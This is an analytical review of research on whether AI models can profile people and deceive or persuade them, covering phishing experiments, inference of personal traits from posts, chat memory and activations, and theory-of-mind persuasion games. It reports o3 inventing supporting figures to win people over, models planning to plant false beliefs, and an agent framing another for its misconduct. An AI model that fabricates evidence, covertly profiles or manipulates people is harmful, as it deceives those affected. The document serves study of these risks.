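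Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments, and the prediction failed. The first 15 mostly used standard tests in which participants judged strangers' emotions from their faces or postures, or told real smiles from fake ones. Participants told to take the stranger's perspective tried harder and took longer than those given no instructions, but overall they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. On the test used most often, this was a difference of roughly one face in 24. In a lie-detection test, both groups judged just under five of ten answers correctly, no better than chance.

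These tests gave people very little information. In the next nine experiments, participants predicted the tastes, opinions or impressions of a romantic partner or of someone they had just met. Perspective-taking again did not reliably improve accuracy, and it slightly reduced accuracy on one of three measures.

One reason may be that people normally assume others think as they do, which is a fairly good shortcut. Taking someone's perspective can weaken that assumption without supplying anything better. Suppose a man who loves Paris has to guess whether his wife would like to spend a year there. Couples tend to agree, so "yes" is a good guess. If he instead imagines her day and decides that she would miss her colleagues, he may wrongly guess "no". Perspective-taking does help when the two people clearly differ and the usual mistake is to overlook the difference, as with Sally and her marble.

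This makes it less clear how perspective-taking helped the MBA negotiators. Eyal and colleagues note that it may have made them more willing to cooperate, or to act on what they already knew about the other side, without giving them any new insight. They also criticise the study by Gilin and colleagues that found perspective-takers to be more accurate about what others thought. Participants in that study judged invented people, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched the researchers' assessment.

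The final experiment involved 104 couples. One partner guessed how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Before guessing, some participants spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person, while others spent the time asking their partner about the statements. Random guessing would get about three ratings exactly right.

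| What the guesser did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Guesser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

People who imagined their partner's day got fewer answers exactly right, which could be chance, but their guesses were also further from the truth on average, and that difference is statistically significant (p = .031). People who discussed half of the statements with their partner improved only on that half. They learned particular facts from the conversation but gained no general insight into their partner, whom many had known for years.

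Asking people what they think unsurprisingly helps someone find out. The more useful finding is that the guessers could not tell how well they were doing. They rated their confidence about the same in every group. Those who had imagined their partner's day thought they had more than 13 answers right when they had about four. A con artist who relied on intuition alone might be just as overconfident.

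This applies to fraud only in part. The comparison groups were free to think about the other person in their own way, so the experiments show only that an instruction to try harder does not help, not that understanding people is useless. The guessers also got no feedback. A fraudster on the telephone can try a story, hear the victim hesitate, and try another, which is closer to asking the victim what they think than to imagining it.

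### Giving a phisher more to go on

If information about a target matters more than the effort to imagine the target's mind, then giving attackers more information should make them more successful. *SpearSim* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2021) presents a simulation to test this, and *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment with 28 groups of four students. In each group, one student played an attacker and the other three, who believed the study was about how people manage email, handled the inboxes of fictional office workers. The attacker's messages arrived among real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company.

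Each attacker wrote three messages to each of three targets, adapting templates for stealing a bank login, stealing a work login, or getting the target to download an attachment. Half of the attackers knew only the target's name, gender, location, birth date and education. The other half also knew about the target's family, banks, employer, job and co-workers. An attack succeeded if the target chose to respond at once or flagged the message to follow up later.

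The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 2.97 times as high for the better-informed attackers (p = .016). If 30 percent of the less-informed attackers' messages had succeeded, for example, about 56 percent of the better-informed attackers' messages would have, which is less than twice the rate. That is a large effect, but the study had only 14 attackers in each condition, and the targets were role-playing with nothing of their own to lose.

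How the information helped is less clear. The better-informed attackers made about 167 more edits per message on average, and more heavily edited messages succeeded more often, so some of their advantage may have come from effort. Using the target's name made no detectable difference. Messages that mentioned Enron, the target's employer, got 15.9 percent more responses than messages that did not. Among the better-informed attackers, Xu found no significant difference between messages that used only basic details and messages that also drew on the target's family or job, but some of these groups were as small as six messages.

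Who the attacker pretended to be seems to have mattered more. The odds of success were about 13 times as high for messages from a supposed friend, and 26 times as high for messages from a supposed co-worker, as for messages that appeared to come from a company. When Xu controlled for the disguise, the better-informed attackers' advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = .16). This would make sense if personal information helps mainly by suggesting a good disguise. However, attackers most often posed as friends or colleagues when adapting the attachment template, which was mostly about job applications and was far more successful overall than the bank template, so the apparent effect of the disguise may be due to the story in the message instead.

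Fluency also helped. Attackers whose first language was English succeeded 1.76 more times out of nine than the others. This advantage doesn't depend on knowledge of the target, and an attacker could also get it by writing with an AI model.

Xu did not measure whether any attacker tried to imagine the target's thoughts, so the experiment is about information rather than perspective-taking as such, though someone still has to work out how to use that information. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working Americans simulated phishing emails that an AI model had written about their own jobs. Details that fitted a person's role and routine made an email more convincing, while wrong or vague ones made it suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, but their explanations suggest that a bad guess about a target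 can be worse than no guess. Eyal and colleagues found that imagining another person's perspective without facts produces many bad guesses, so organised scammers have a good reason to keep profiles of their victims.

### What carries over to a machine

The first premise of the argument about AI, that understanding a target helps people exploit that target, holds up reasonably well if understanding means having true and relevant information. SpearSim supports it directly, though in a small role-playing experiment. In the training studies, some grasp of other people's beliefs helped children begin to lie. There is little support for the stronger claim that adults deceive a victim more successfully when they make an extra effort to imagine the victim's mind.

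The experiments on motive apply least to AI models. People in them seem to have taken more or lied more because they feared that a rival would get the better of them. An AI model need not have anything like that fear. The AI negotiators that learned the other side's price limit conceded more, whereas reactive egoism would have made them demand more. A model might still expect a rival to cheat and recommend cheating first, since it has learned from text written by people who reason that way. Experiments on people cannot show whether it will. A criminal who uses a model supplies the motive, so the model doesn't need one.

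The advantage of having information does not depend on human emotions. A machine that can read someone's old messages, or draw the person into conversation and remember the answers, can get the kind of information that helped both the couples and the phishers. It could benefit without imagining anyone's inner life if it gets the facts right and uses them.

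## What AI models can work out about the person they address

A model can learn about its target from what the person reveals in conversation or from information the system saved from an earlier one. A model with a search tool can also find public profiles and posts, and one running on a phone or watch may have access to the person's location, photographs or heart rate. To check a model's guesses, some researchers ask the people concerned, some have annotators read the same text, and others invent a person and generate text to fit. The accuracy they report depends heavily on the method.

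### Guesses from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Much later work builds on this test. In one illustration of how slight the cues could be, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a hook turn, and GPT-4 identifies the city as Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

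GPT-4, the best of the nine models, was right 85.5 percent of the time with its first guess and 95.2 percent with three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and place of birth (92.7 percent), and worst on education (67.8 percent) and income (62.5 percent). It still got about 55 percent of locations right after a commercial tool had stripped place names from the comments, because slang and local habits remained.

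These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability. The researchers took the comments from 381 forums that they thought likely to reveal personal details. They labelled the attributes themselves by reading the comments, without asking the Reddit users, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers. The scores excluded attributes that the readers could not make out. The final test used 1,066 labels, about two of the eight attributes per person, so it cannot show how well GPT-4 would have guessed the other six.

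Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that tries to draw out a user's location, age and sex while making friendly conversation. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot guessed right 59.2 percent of the time overall and 67.9 percent of the time for sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time. Real people might reveal more or less than GPT-4 did.

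A fraudster would often want more detail than these categories provide. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models guessed people's occupations and interests from 50 tweets per person. Gemini did best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek performed about equally well on broad occupational groups, but both got worse when the groups were narrower. *SPARC* (2026) points out that the main datasets in this field consist of written posts, so they are of little use for judging what a model could infer from a phone call.

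### Guesses from real conversations

People may reveal less about themselves when talking to a chatbot about other things than when posting on a forum about their own lives. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants had reported their own demographic details. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess seven attributes from one conversation at a time, and got answers for 7,481 conversations.

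The table compares Kimi's score, in effect its percentage of right guesses, with two strategies that ignore the conversation.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the commonest answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Age group | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
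| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

Kimi predicted only English proficiency and gender more accurately than a program that always gave the most common answer. It did no better than that program on religion, the attribute here that comes closest to a person's values. On ethnicity, Kimi scored 68.4 percent, while the program would have scored 73.2 percent.

The test was harder than the Reddit one because Kimi saw only one conversation, which might contain no clue to someone's marital status. To save computing costs, the researchers also switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning before answering. Kimi might have done better with it on, and newer models might do better too. The two results are compatible because models are good at picking up personal facts that a careful reader could find in a text, but many conversations contain few such facts.

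A model can also treat people differently without working out who they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions, such as what salary to ask for, to the end of each conversation and had three smaller models answer them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, and the topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the salary. Talk of luxury travel raised the figure, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. Younger people talk more about looking for jobs, so they got slightly lower recommendations, probably without the models inferring their age.

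### Memory and sensors

Stored memory lets an AI system learn about a user over many conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested them under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories. In 96 percent of cases, the researchers found no request in the user's message to remember anything, so ChatGPT had apparently saved the information without being asked.

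About 28 percent of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, such as names, and 52 percent contained psychological information, including the user's feelings, desires, intentions or beliefs. One memory records that a user fears failure, particularly when making major career decisions, which would be more useful to a manipulator than the user's age. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked, but 35 percent of participants had health information in memory. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 percent of the time.

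Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a memory can fit what someone said and still be wrong about them, as when a chatbot mistakes a nurse for a patient.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes chat histories as rich stores of preferences, habits and secrets. Someone who steals a chat history therefore has much less to infer about its owner. Even without a theft, a model can infer more about a person over repeated conversations, as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes, so a test on a single conversation may underestimate what an assistant could work out about someone who has used it for a long time.

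The same paper lists images and activity records as material for inference. A phone that is at one address every night and at a hospital every weekday suggests where its owner lives and works, but the owner could be a nurse or someone visiting a sick husband. A researcher would have to ask the owner to check the guess. Accuracy on Reddit comments is a poor guide to accuracy on this kind of data, because the clues are places and times instead of words.

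### Profiles from public pages

People on professional networks publish many of the facts a fraudster would want. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) tested a system of language models on the public Facebook and LinkedIn pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals. They recruited the participants from their own network and had them check the results. When the system extracted stated facts, such as jobs and degrees, 97.9 percent of the items were correct, and it missed 3.4 percent of what it should have found. Analyzing each profile cost between 14 and 18 cents.

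The system also inferred things the participants had not stated, including their interests, the direction of their careers and how careful they were about privacy. The participants rated these inferences 4.73 on average on a scale from 0 to 5. Almost anyone might rate a vague or flattering description highly, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the match with stated facts. Four of the 14 listed incorrect data among the system's weaknesses.

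Casoria and Romano then tested whether a profile helps predict which approach a person would respond to. They asked each participant 12 questions about personalised ways of engaging them, covering careers, communication style and interests. Each question had four options based on the participant's profile. The participant ranked the options, and the system predicted the ranking. It got the first choice right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

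They compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau. Four options make six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs the system ordered correctly minus the number it ordered incorrectly, divided by six. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match, and random guessing averages 0. The system averaged 0.36, which means it ordered about four of the six pairs correctly, compared with three by chance. It predicted 15 percent of rankings exactly, compared with about 4 percent by chance.

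The average was above zero for every participant, so luck probably doesn't explain the result, even with so few people. The system did best on communication style (0.54) and worst on interests (0.23), perhaps because how people write varies less than what they post about.

Random ranking is a weak comparison, however. If most professionals prefer a short, polite message to a pushy one, a system could beat chance without knowing anything about the individual. Comparing its predictions with ones made from a stranger's profile would show how much the person's own profile added. Casoria and Romano also did not carry out any attacks, and someone who ranks an approach first in a questionnaire would not necessarily fall for it.

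### Looking for the user inside the network

A model may hold information about its user that it never mentions. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then fed the conversations to Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and recorded its activations.

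Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise each trait. The probe multiplies each of 5,120 activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user is over 64. The best probe for each trait was right between 94 and 98 percent of the time on conversations not used to train it. The researchers took this as evidence that the AI model has an internal representation of the user.

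In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested whether the text alone could explain those scores. He trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, with no access to the network. It was right 92 to 98 percent of the time, and every published score for Chen and colleagues' trait-reading probes fell within its margin of error. The models that wrote the conversations had been instructed to make each user's trait show, so the clues were in the text itself.

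Garg calls the text classifier's score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling. A probe can show that the network has worked something out only in the gap between them, so he calculates

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In other research, on whether models represent the truth of a statement, a text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.49 on translations, while the probes scored 0.97. The probes therefore closed 94 percent of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect score. For user traits, text classifiers already score so high that there is almost no gap to close. Garg concludes that the accuracies for user traits neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

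Tests on real people are less impressive. In the PRISM conversations, probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on two smaller models usually beat the simple baselines, but scored at most about 70 when choosing between two equally common groups. Chen and colleagues tested their probes with 19 volunteers. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average, while always guessing a college-educated adult woman would have averaged about 86 percent. All 19 volunteers had college degrees, 11 were women, and probably all fell into the "adult" category, which ran from 18 to 64.

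Chen and colleagues also tested whether altering the activations changed the answers. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of the direction that a probe associates with a trait to the activations. For each trait they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had GPT-4 judge which of two altered answers suited which kind of user. With the most effective probes, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100 percent of the questions. When the researchers pushed the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the model said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

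This shows that the direction can influence answers, but not that the model normally uses it. When a user mentions grandchildren, the activations change, and a probe can learn to read age from that change even if nothing later in the network depends on age. The experiment also found that the probe that read gender more accurately (94 percent against 91) was worse at changing answers (80 percent against 93).

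Pushing a model's activations hard enough can also produce behaviour the model would never show on its own. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that as they pushed harder towards a demographic group, the answers mentioned the group more and more, until they contained only its name. Removing the information and finding that the model stopped tailoring its answers would be better evidence that the model ordinarily uses it. The researchers tried something similar by pushing activations towards "no information", but indirect references to the stereotyped group became more common.

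### Stereotypes and the cost of a wrong guess

That 2025 study mainly examined what models assume about users from stereotypes. The researchers tested three small open models on 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which a user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. When the user's interests were stereotypically Asian, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent when the interests were neutral. Even when users stated their gender, a probe on Llama 3.1 classified it wrongly up to 38.6 percent of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender.

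Such assumptions are easy to miss. When the researchers asked directly about the user's demographics, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. But when a user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama's story included Korean street food and K-pop.

Errors can also be more common for some groups than others. In the study with 19 volunteers, Chen and colleagues found that the probes were right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women, averaged over all turns. Casoria and Romano describe earlier research in which models with web access guessed the demographics of X users from public profiles, and showed systematic bias when they had little information.

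A model can lose the user's trust by guessing wrong. Ten of the 19 volunteers, who could see the system's guesses on a display, said their trust depended on whether those guesses were right. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. These volunteers were using a harmless assistant. In the study by Francia and colleagues, some participants found wrong job details suspicious, which suggests that someone already wary of a stranger's email may be less forgiving.

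A rough calculation shows how accurate an attacker's guess has to be to improve a message. Suppose that a generic message fools 10 people in 100, a message with a correct personal detail fools 14, and one with a wrong detail fools 4. If the guess is right with probability *p*, using it fools more people than the generic message when 14*p* + 4(1 − *p*) is more than 10, or when *p* is above 60 percent. On these invented figures, an attacker would do much better by using GPT-4's guesses about where Reddit users lived, slightly better by using its guesses about their income, and worse by using Kimi's guesses about education.

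An attacker can partly avoid this problem by leaving out doubtful details, but has to know which ones are doubtful. A model's stated confidence may not help much. The Social-HUMINT system was least confident about the direction of people's careers (3.31 out of 5), yet participants rated those inferences among its most accurate (4.86). In a live conversation, a model can ask a question instead of guessing. It can also use a guess to choose its tone or topic without stating it as fact, so the other person is less likely to notice if the guess is wrong.

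## Whether models plan around a person's beliefs

A con artist may chat with a victim for several minutes to learn what they know and want before choosing a story. To do the same, a model has to notice what it does not know about someone, find it out, and choose its words to fit. OpenAI's o3 failed a strict test of this ability, yet it persuaded people more often than human persuaders did.

### From predicting a belief to changing one

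Most tests of theory of mind in language models consist of a story and questions about its characters. Suppose a carton of milk has gone sour, and a customer who hasn't opened it takes it to the till. The questions might be whether she knows the milk is sour and what she will do next. The correct answers are that she doesn't know and that she will pay for it.

Models often identify what a person believes but fail to predict what that person will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open models on a large set of matched questions about a character's beliefs and behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognised the character's belief 99.4 percent of the time but predicted her behaviour only 28.9 percent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The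 much lower score suggests that the model based its predictions on information the character didn't have. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2 percent, so part of the problem was that the model did not use the belief unprompted.

Models sometimes fail on such stories for reasons other than poor reasoning about beliefs. Researchers have altered the classic theory-of-mind stories so that the character is no longer mistaken, for instance by making a bag transparent. Models often miss the change, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of the errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world. A model that fails to infer that people can see into a transparent bag will answer wrongly however well it reasons about beliefs.

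Even a model that predicts correctly may not act on its prediction. *DialToM* (2026) calls predicting what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and adapting one's own actions to them "functional" theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that has only the literal kind to a player who correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock, then plays scissors. The AI car sellers that identified a buyer's priorities and conceded them without getting anything in return made much the same mistake.

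Changing a person's belief takes more than tracking it. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) points out that a model in a conversation has to both track and influence its partner's state of mind. It must predict how the partner would react to each thing it could say, and leave out anything that would backfire.

### A game of selective telling

Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames that requires these steps. A persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one version, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

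The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each outcome, which counts as +1, −1 or 0. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each outcome, which also counts as +1, −1 or 0. The target scores each proposal by multiplying the two numbers for each effect it knows about and adding the results.

Suppose the target likes all three outcomes and, from what it knows, scores A and B at 0 and C at 1. The persuader wants it to choose A. The target doesn't yet know that A raises speed, B raises speed and trust, and C lowers safety.

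| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its first choice in a tie |
| A raises speed, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader can win without lying, by revealing two facts and withholding the other two. If it reveals all four, it loses, because B is the best proposal for the target. The target ends up better off with A than it would have been with C, but never learns that B was better still.

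The right facts to reveal depend on the target. If this target disliked fast development, learning that A raises speed would lower A's score to −1. In Moore and colleagues' "revealed" condition, the persuader can see the target's values and knowledge, and can solve the puzzle with a single message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes.

Blurting out facts at random seldom works. Two of the nine facts help, two do harm, and the target already knows the other five. If a persuader picks a fact at random *n* times, with repeats allowed, the chance of revealing both helpful facts and neither harmful one is

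(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first part is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of picking both helpful ones, given that no harmful ones were picked. Making six picks gives the best chance of winning, 7.5 percent.

### One bot and two groups of people

Moore and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a more realistic target than the last. The first target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score, and it answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the second experiment, people played the bot's part with values the researchers assigned them. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

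The persuaders were either o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, or people recruited online. The last two columns of the table give the average number of questions persuaders asked and facts they revealed per game when the target's mind was hidden.

| Target | Persuader | Success, mind hidden | Success, mind revealed | Questions asked | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
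| Bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target thought, but three times as well as people when it was shown this information. Each figure is based on about 200 games. People asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts. Many people found the game hard, and some never won, but a few won every time.

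For example, in one game that o3 lost, its first message praised A for speeding up development and raising trust, and criticised B and C, before it had asked the target bot anything. It later learned that the bot disliked both effects. It then made up numbers to argue that the effect on safety outweighed the others, but this argument didn't sway the bot.

The same approach worked much better on people. With role-players whose mental states were hidden from it, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that, after the same conversations, the bot would have picked o3's proposal only 2 percent of the time. So o3 had rarely found the right pair of facts, and must have won people over in some other way.

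Ties explain part of the difference. The bot stuck to its first choice when two proposals scored the same, while people seem to have been willing to go along with the persuader when doing so left them no worse off. By their assigned values, people almost never chose a worse proposal than the bot would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose a better one. This falls well short of fraud, but the targets still missed out. They earned a dollar each time they picked the proposal that was best for them and made nine cents on average, while human persuaders made 55 cents.

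People also volunteer information, so a persuader can learn about them without asking. In one game about ocean energy, a target with real preferences said that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3, which could already see this person's survey answers, replied that its proposal was therefore the right one. It added that the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 percent and that towns would get a 2 percent royalty. o3 invented these details, since the game specifies only whether each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect an outcome. It fitted its argument to what the person cared about, but fabricated evidence can also persuade someone whose values the persuader does not know.

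Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding its targets with information, and larger experiments have found that dense factual content persuades people. In these games, however, the number of facts a persuader revealed did not predict success. In the role-playing experiment, longer messages were associated with less success after the researchers controlled for who was persuading. In some messages, o3 tried to change what people valued, for example by arguing that strict safety controls hide problems, and this tactic may also have helped.

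### How much the model gained from knowing its target

The gain from knowing about the target is the difference between the revealed and hidden conditions. o3 gained 59 percentage points against the bot, 15 against role-players and 51 against people with their own values. The corresponding changes for human persuaders were −7, 1 and 17 points respectively, none of them statistically significant. At face value, o3 made good use of what it knew about its targets, unlike the AI negotiators that did worse when they learned the other side's limit.

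Only the result with the bot is solid, though. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which a person's first choice did not fit that person's assigned or estimated values, because those games did not start from the intended position. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with role-players and 224 of the 370 with real preferences. Among the games with real preferences, the exclusions removed 78 percent of o3's revealed games but only 52 percent of the human persuaders' revealed games. The 94 percent figure comes from the 18 revealed games o3 had left, of which it won 17. The 43 percent figure for hidden games comes from 23 games.

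Some of the exclusions are also debatable. A short survey is a crude measure of what someone values, so a first choice that did not match it may have been sensible. When the researchers put the excluded games back in, the odds ratio for o3's gain with real preferences fell from about 22 to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .127). In the original analysis, o3 also gained significantly more from the information than people did (p = .043), but that result would not have been significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses, and the difference disappeared when the excluded games were included.

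By contrast, o3 kept its advantage over human persuaders with or without the exclusions. With the exclusions in place, the advantage was significant only when minds were revealed. Moore and colleagues had written in an earlier abstract that models beat people in every condition, but they softened that claim in the revised paper. With the excluded games restored, o3 also beat human persuaders when minds were hidden, clearly with real preferences (p = .007) and marginally with role-players (p = .048). But the people it beat were online participants writing messages of about 17 words, not professional salespeople or practised swindlers.

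There is good evidence that o3 is more persuasive than ordinary people, but much weaker evidence that this comes from modelling the minds of the people it persuades.

### Creating beliefs without saying anything

o3 may have failed against the bot because it cannot plan several steps ahead. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested planning without conversation in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. In their test, NCP-ExploreToM, a model receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with and must bring them about by moving people and objects around a building.

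For example, one goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. She does not see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Other goals concern what one character believes about another's beliefs, and the hardest tasks combine three goals.

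The researchers set 600 tasks, 440 of which required at least one false belief. They also turned each task into a story in which the beliefs had already formed, and asked the models questions about it. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the results for tasks with false beliefs.

| Who took the test | Answered all the questions | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
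| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | Not tested | about 55% |

Three of the models were much better at describing false beliefs than at creating them. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, but its answers did not reliably predict its actions, since it succeeded at 74 tasks whose questions it had failed. A safety test that relied on questions would have ranked GPT-5 below the other three models, even though it was by far the best at creating false beliefs.

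GPT-5 also did much better than the human group, although the comparison is not exact. The 40 participants dragged figures around a screen, because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text alone. They had also passed two practice tasks, so they were not a random sample.

True beliefs were easier to create. GPT-5 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, each succeeded at about 88 percent of those tasks, and people at about 89 percent. But Haiku succeeded at only one of the 440 tasks with false beliefs. Characters can often form a true belief just by watching what happens, while giving them a false one requires controlling what each of them sees.

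Slater and colleagues find this difference encouraging for safety because it suggests that models are better at informing people than at deceiving them. But GPT-5, the best model, had the least trouble deceiving, with a difference of only about eight percentage points, compared with about 34 for people.

They also found that models' results varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which may mean that models rely more on verbal associations. GPT-5's success with false beliefs typically varied by about four percentage points between settings, and people's by about two. With only 88 such tasks per setting, chance could explain a difference that small.

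Slater and colleagues give the example of an AI agent using this skill to frame another agent for its own misconduct, by making misleading evidence easy to find and hiding the rest. But the characters in their test go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see. Nothing about their minds is hidden, so the test resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 also did well. The test shows that GPT-5 can plan around beliefs it can work out from what the characters see, but it does not show whether GPT-5 would find out what a stranger believes.

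### Why o3 told before it asked

Moore and colleagues think o3 lacks a causal model of minds. On this view, it has learned which arguments tend to go with which reactions but does not represent how a person's beliefs and desires lead to a choice. They acknowledge that weak planning, limited working memory or a bot that gives too few cues could produce the same scores.

An earlier experiment makes the first explanation less convincing. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model, against the same kind of bot. The model won about 20 percent of games when the target's mind was hidden and 78 percent when it was revealed. The researchers then tested several variations of the hidden condition, with 20 games for each.

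Hinting to o1-preview that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. After seeing one example of a successful game, it won 60 percent of the time. When it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80 percent, about as often as when it was shown the target's mental state. Twenty games is a small sample, but a rise from 20 to 80 percent is too large to attribute to chance.

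To win those games, o1-preview had to ask the right questions and then use the answers to choose its facts. It seems that the model could ask but started arguing by default, because a menu with two options should not have helped so much if it had no idea how beliefs and desires lead to choices. On its first turn, it revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. Developers train chatbots to reply fully to every message, which could create this habit, but the researchers did not test this.

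The explanation does not fit every model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved only when it had to choose between asking and telling. Models without step-by-step reasoning asked many more questions in some versions of the game but won no more often, so they mainly struggled to use the answers.

The bot may also have been an unnatural partner. When it recognised no fact or question in a message, it repeated a stock line about being perfectly rational. It relied on GPT-4o to classify messages, and in a check of 74 messages GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact and 3 of the 17 that asked a question. But human persuaders faced the same bot and did much better than o3 in the hidden condition, so the bot's behaviour cannot fully explain o3's results. At most, it hindered o3 more than it hindered the humans, because o3 learned from conversations in which people usually cooperate.

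Weak planning is a plausible explanation for o3, but less so for GPT-5, given its results with Olivia and the laptop. It is also hard to reconcile with o1-preview's success once that model had to choose between asking and telling, because the game was just as long.

The reason for this failure matters for safety. If models cannot reason about minds, an attacker has to wait for better models. If they can but usually don't ask what the other person believes, an attacker could get much of the improvement by adding an example conversation to the prompt. Developers can also build the missing step into the system. *ToMAP* (2025), for instance, describes a persuader with separate components that predict the other side's objections and attitudes.

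A model may not need to ask people what they want if their actions reveal enough. In Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Model*, models worked out a negotiating opponent's preferences from the history of offers, sometimes better than older methods designed for the purpose. The AI negotiators that often misjudged their partners' priorities did less well, though they had to bargain at the same time.

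### What newer models may do differently

AI companies have released several generations of models since o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun of MindGames on a model later than o3, so the 6 percent figure may not describe current systems.

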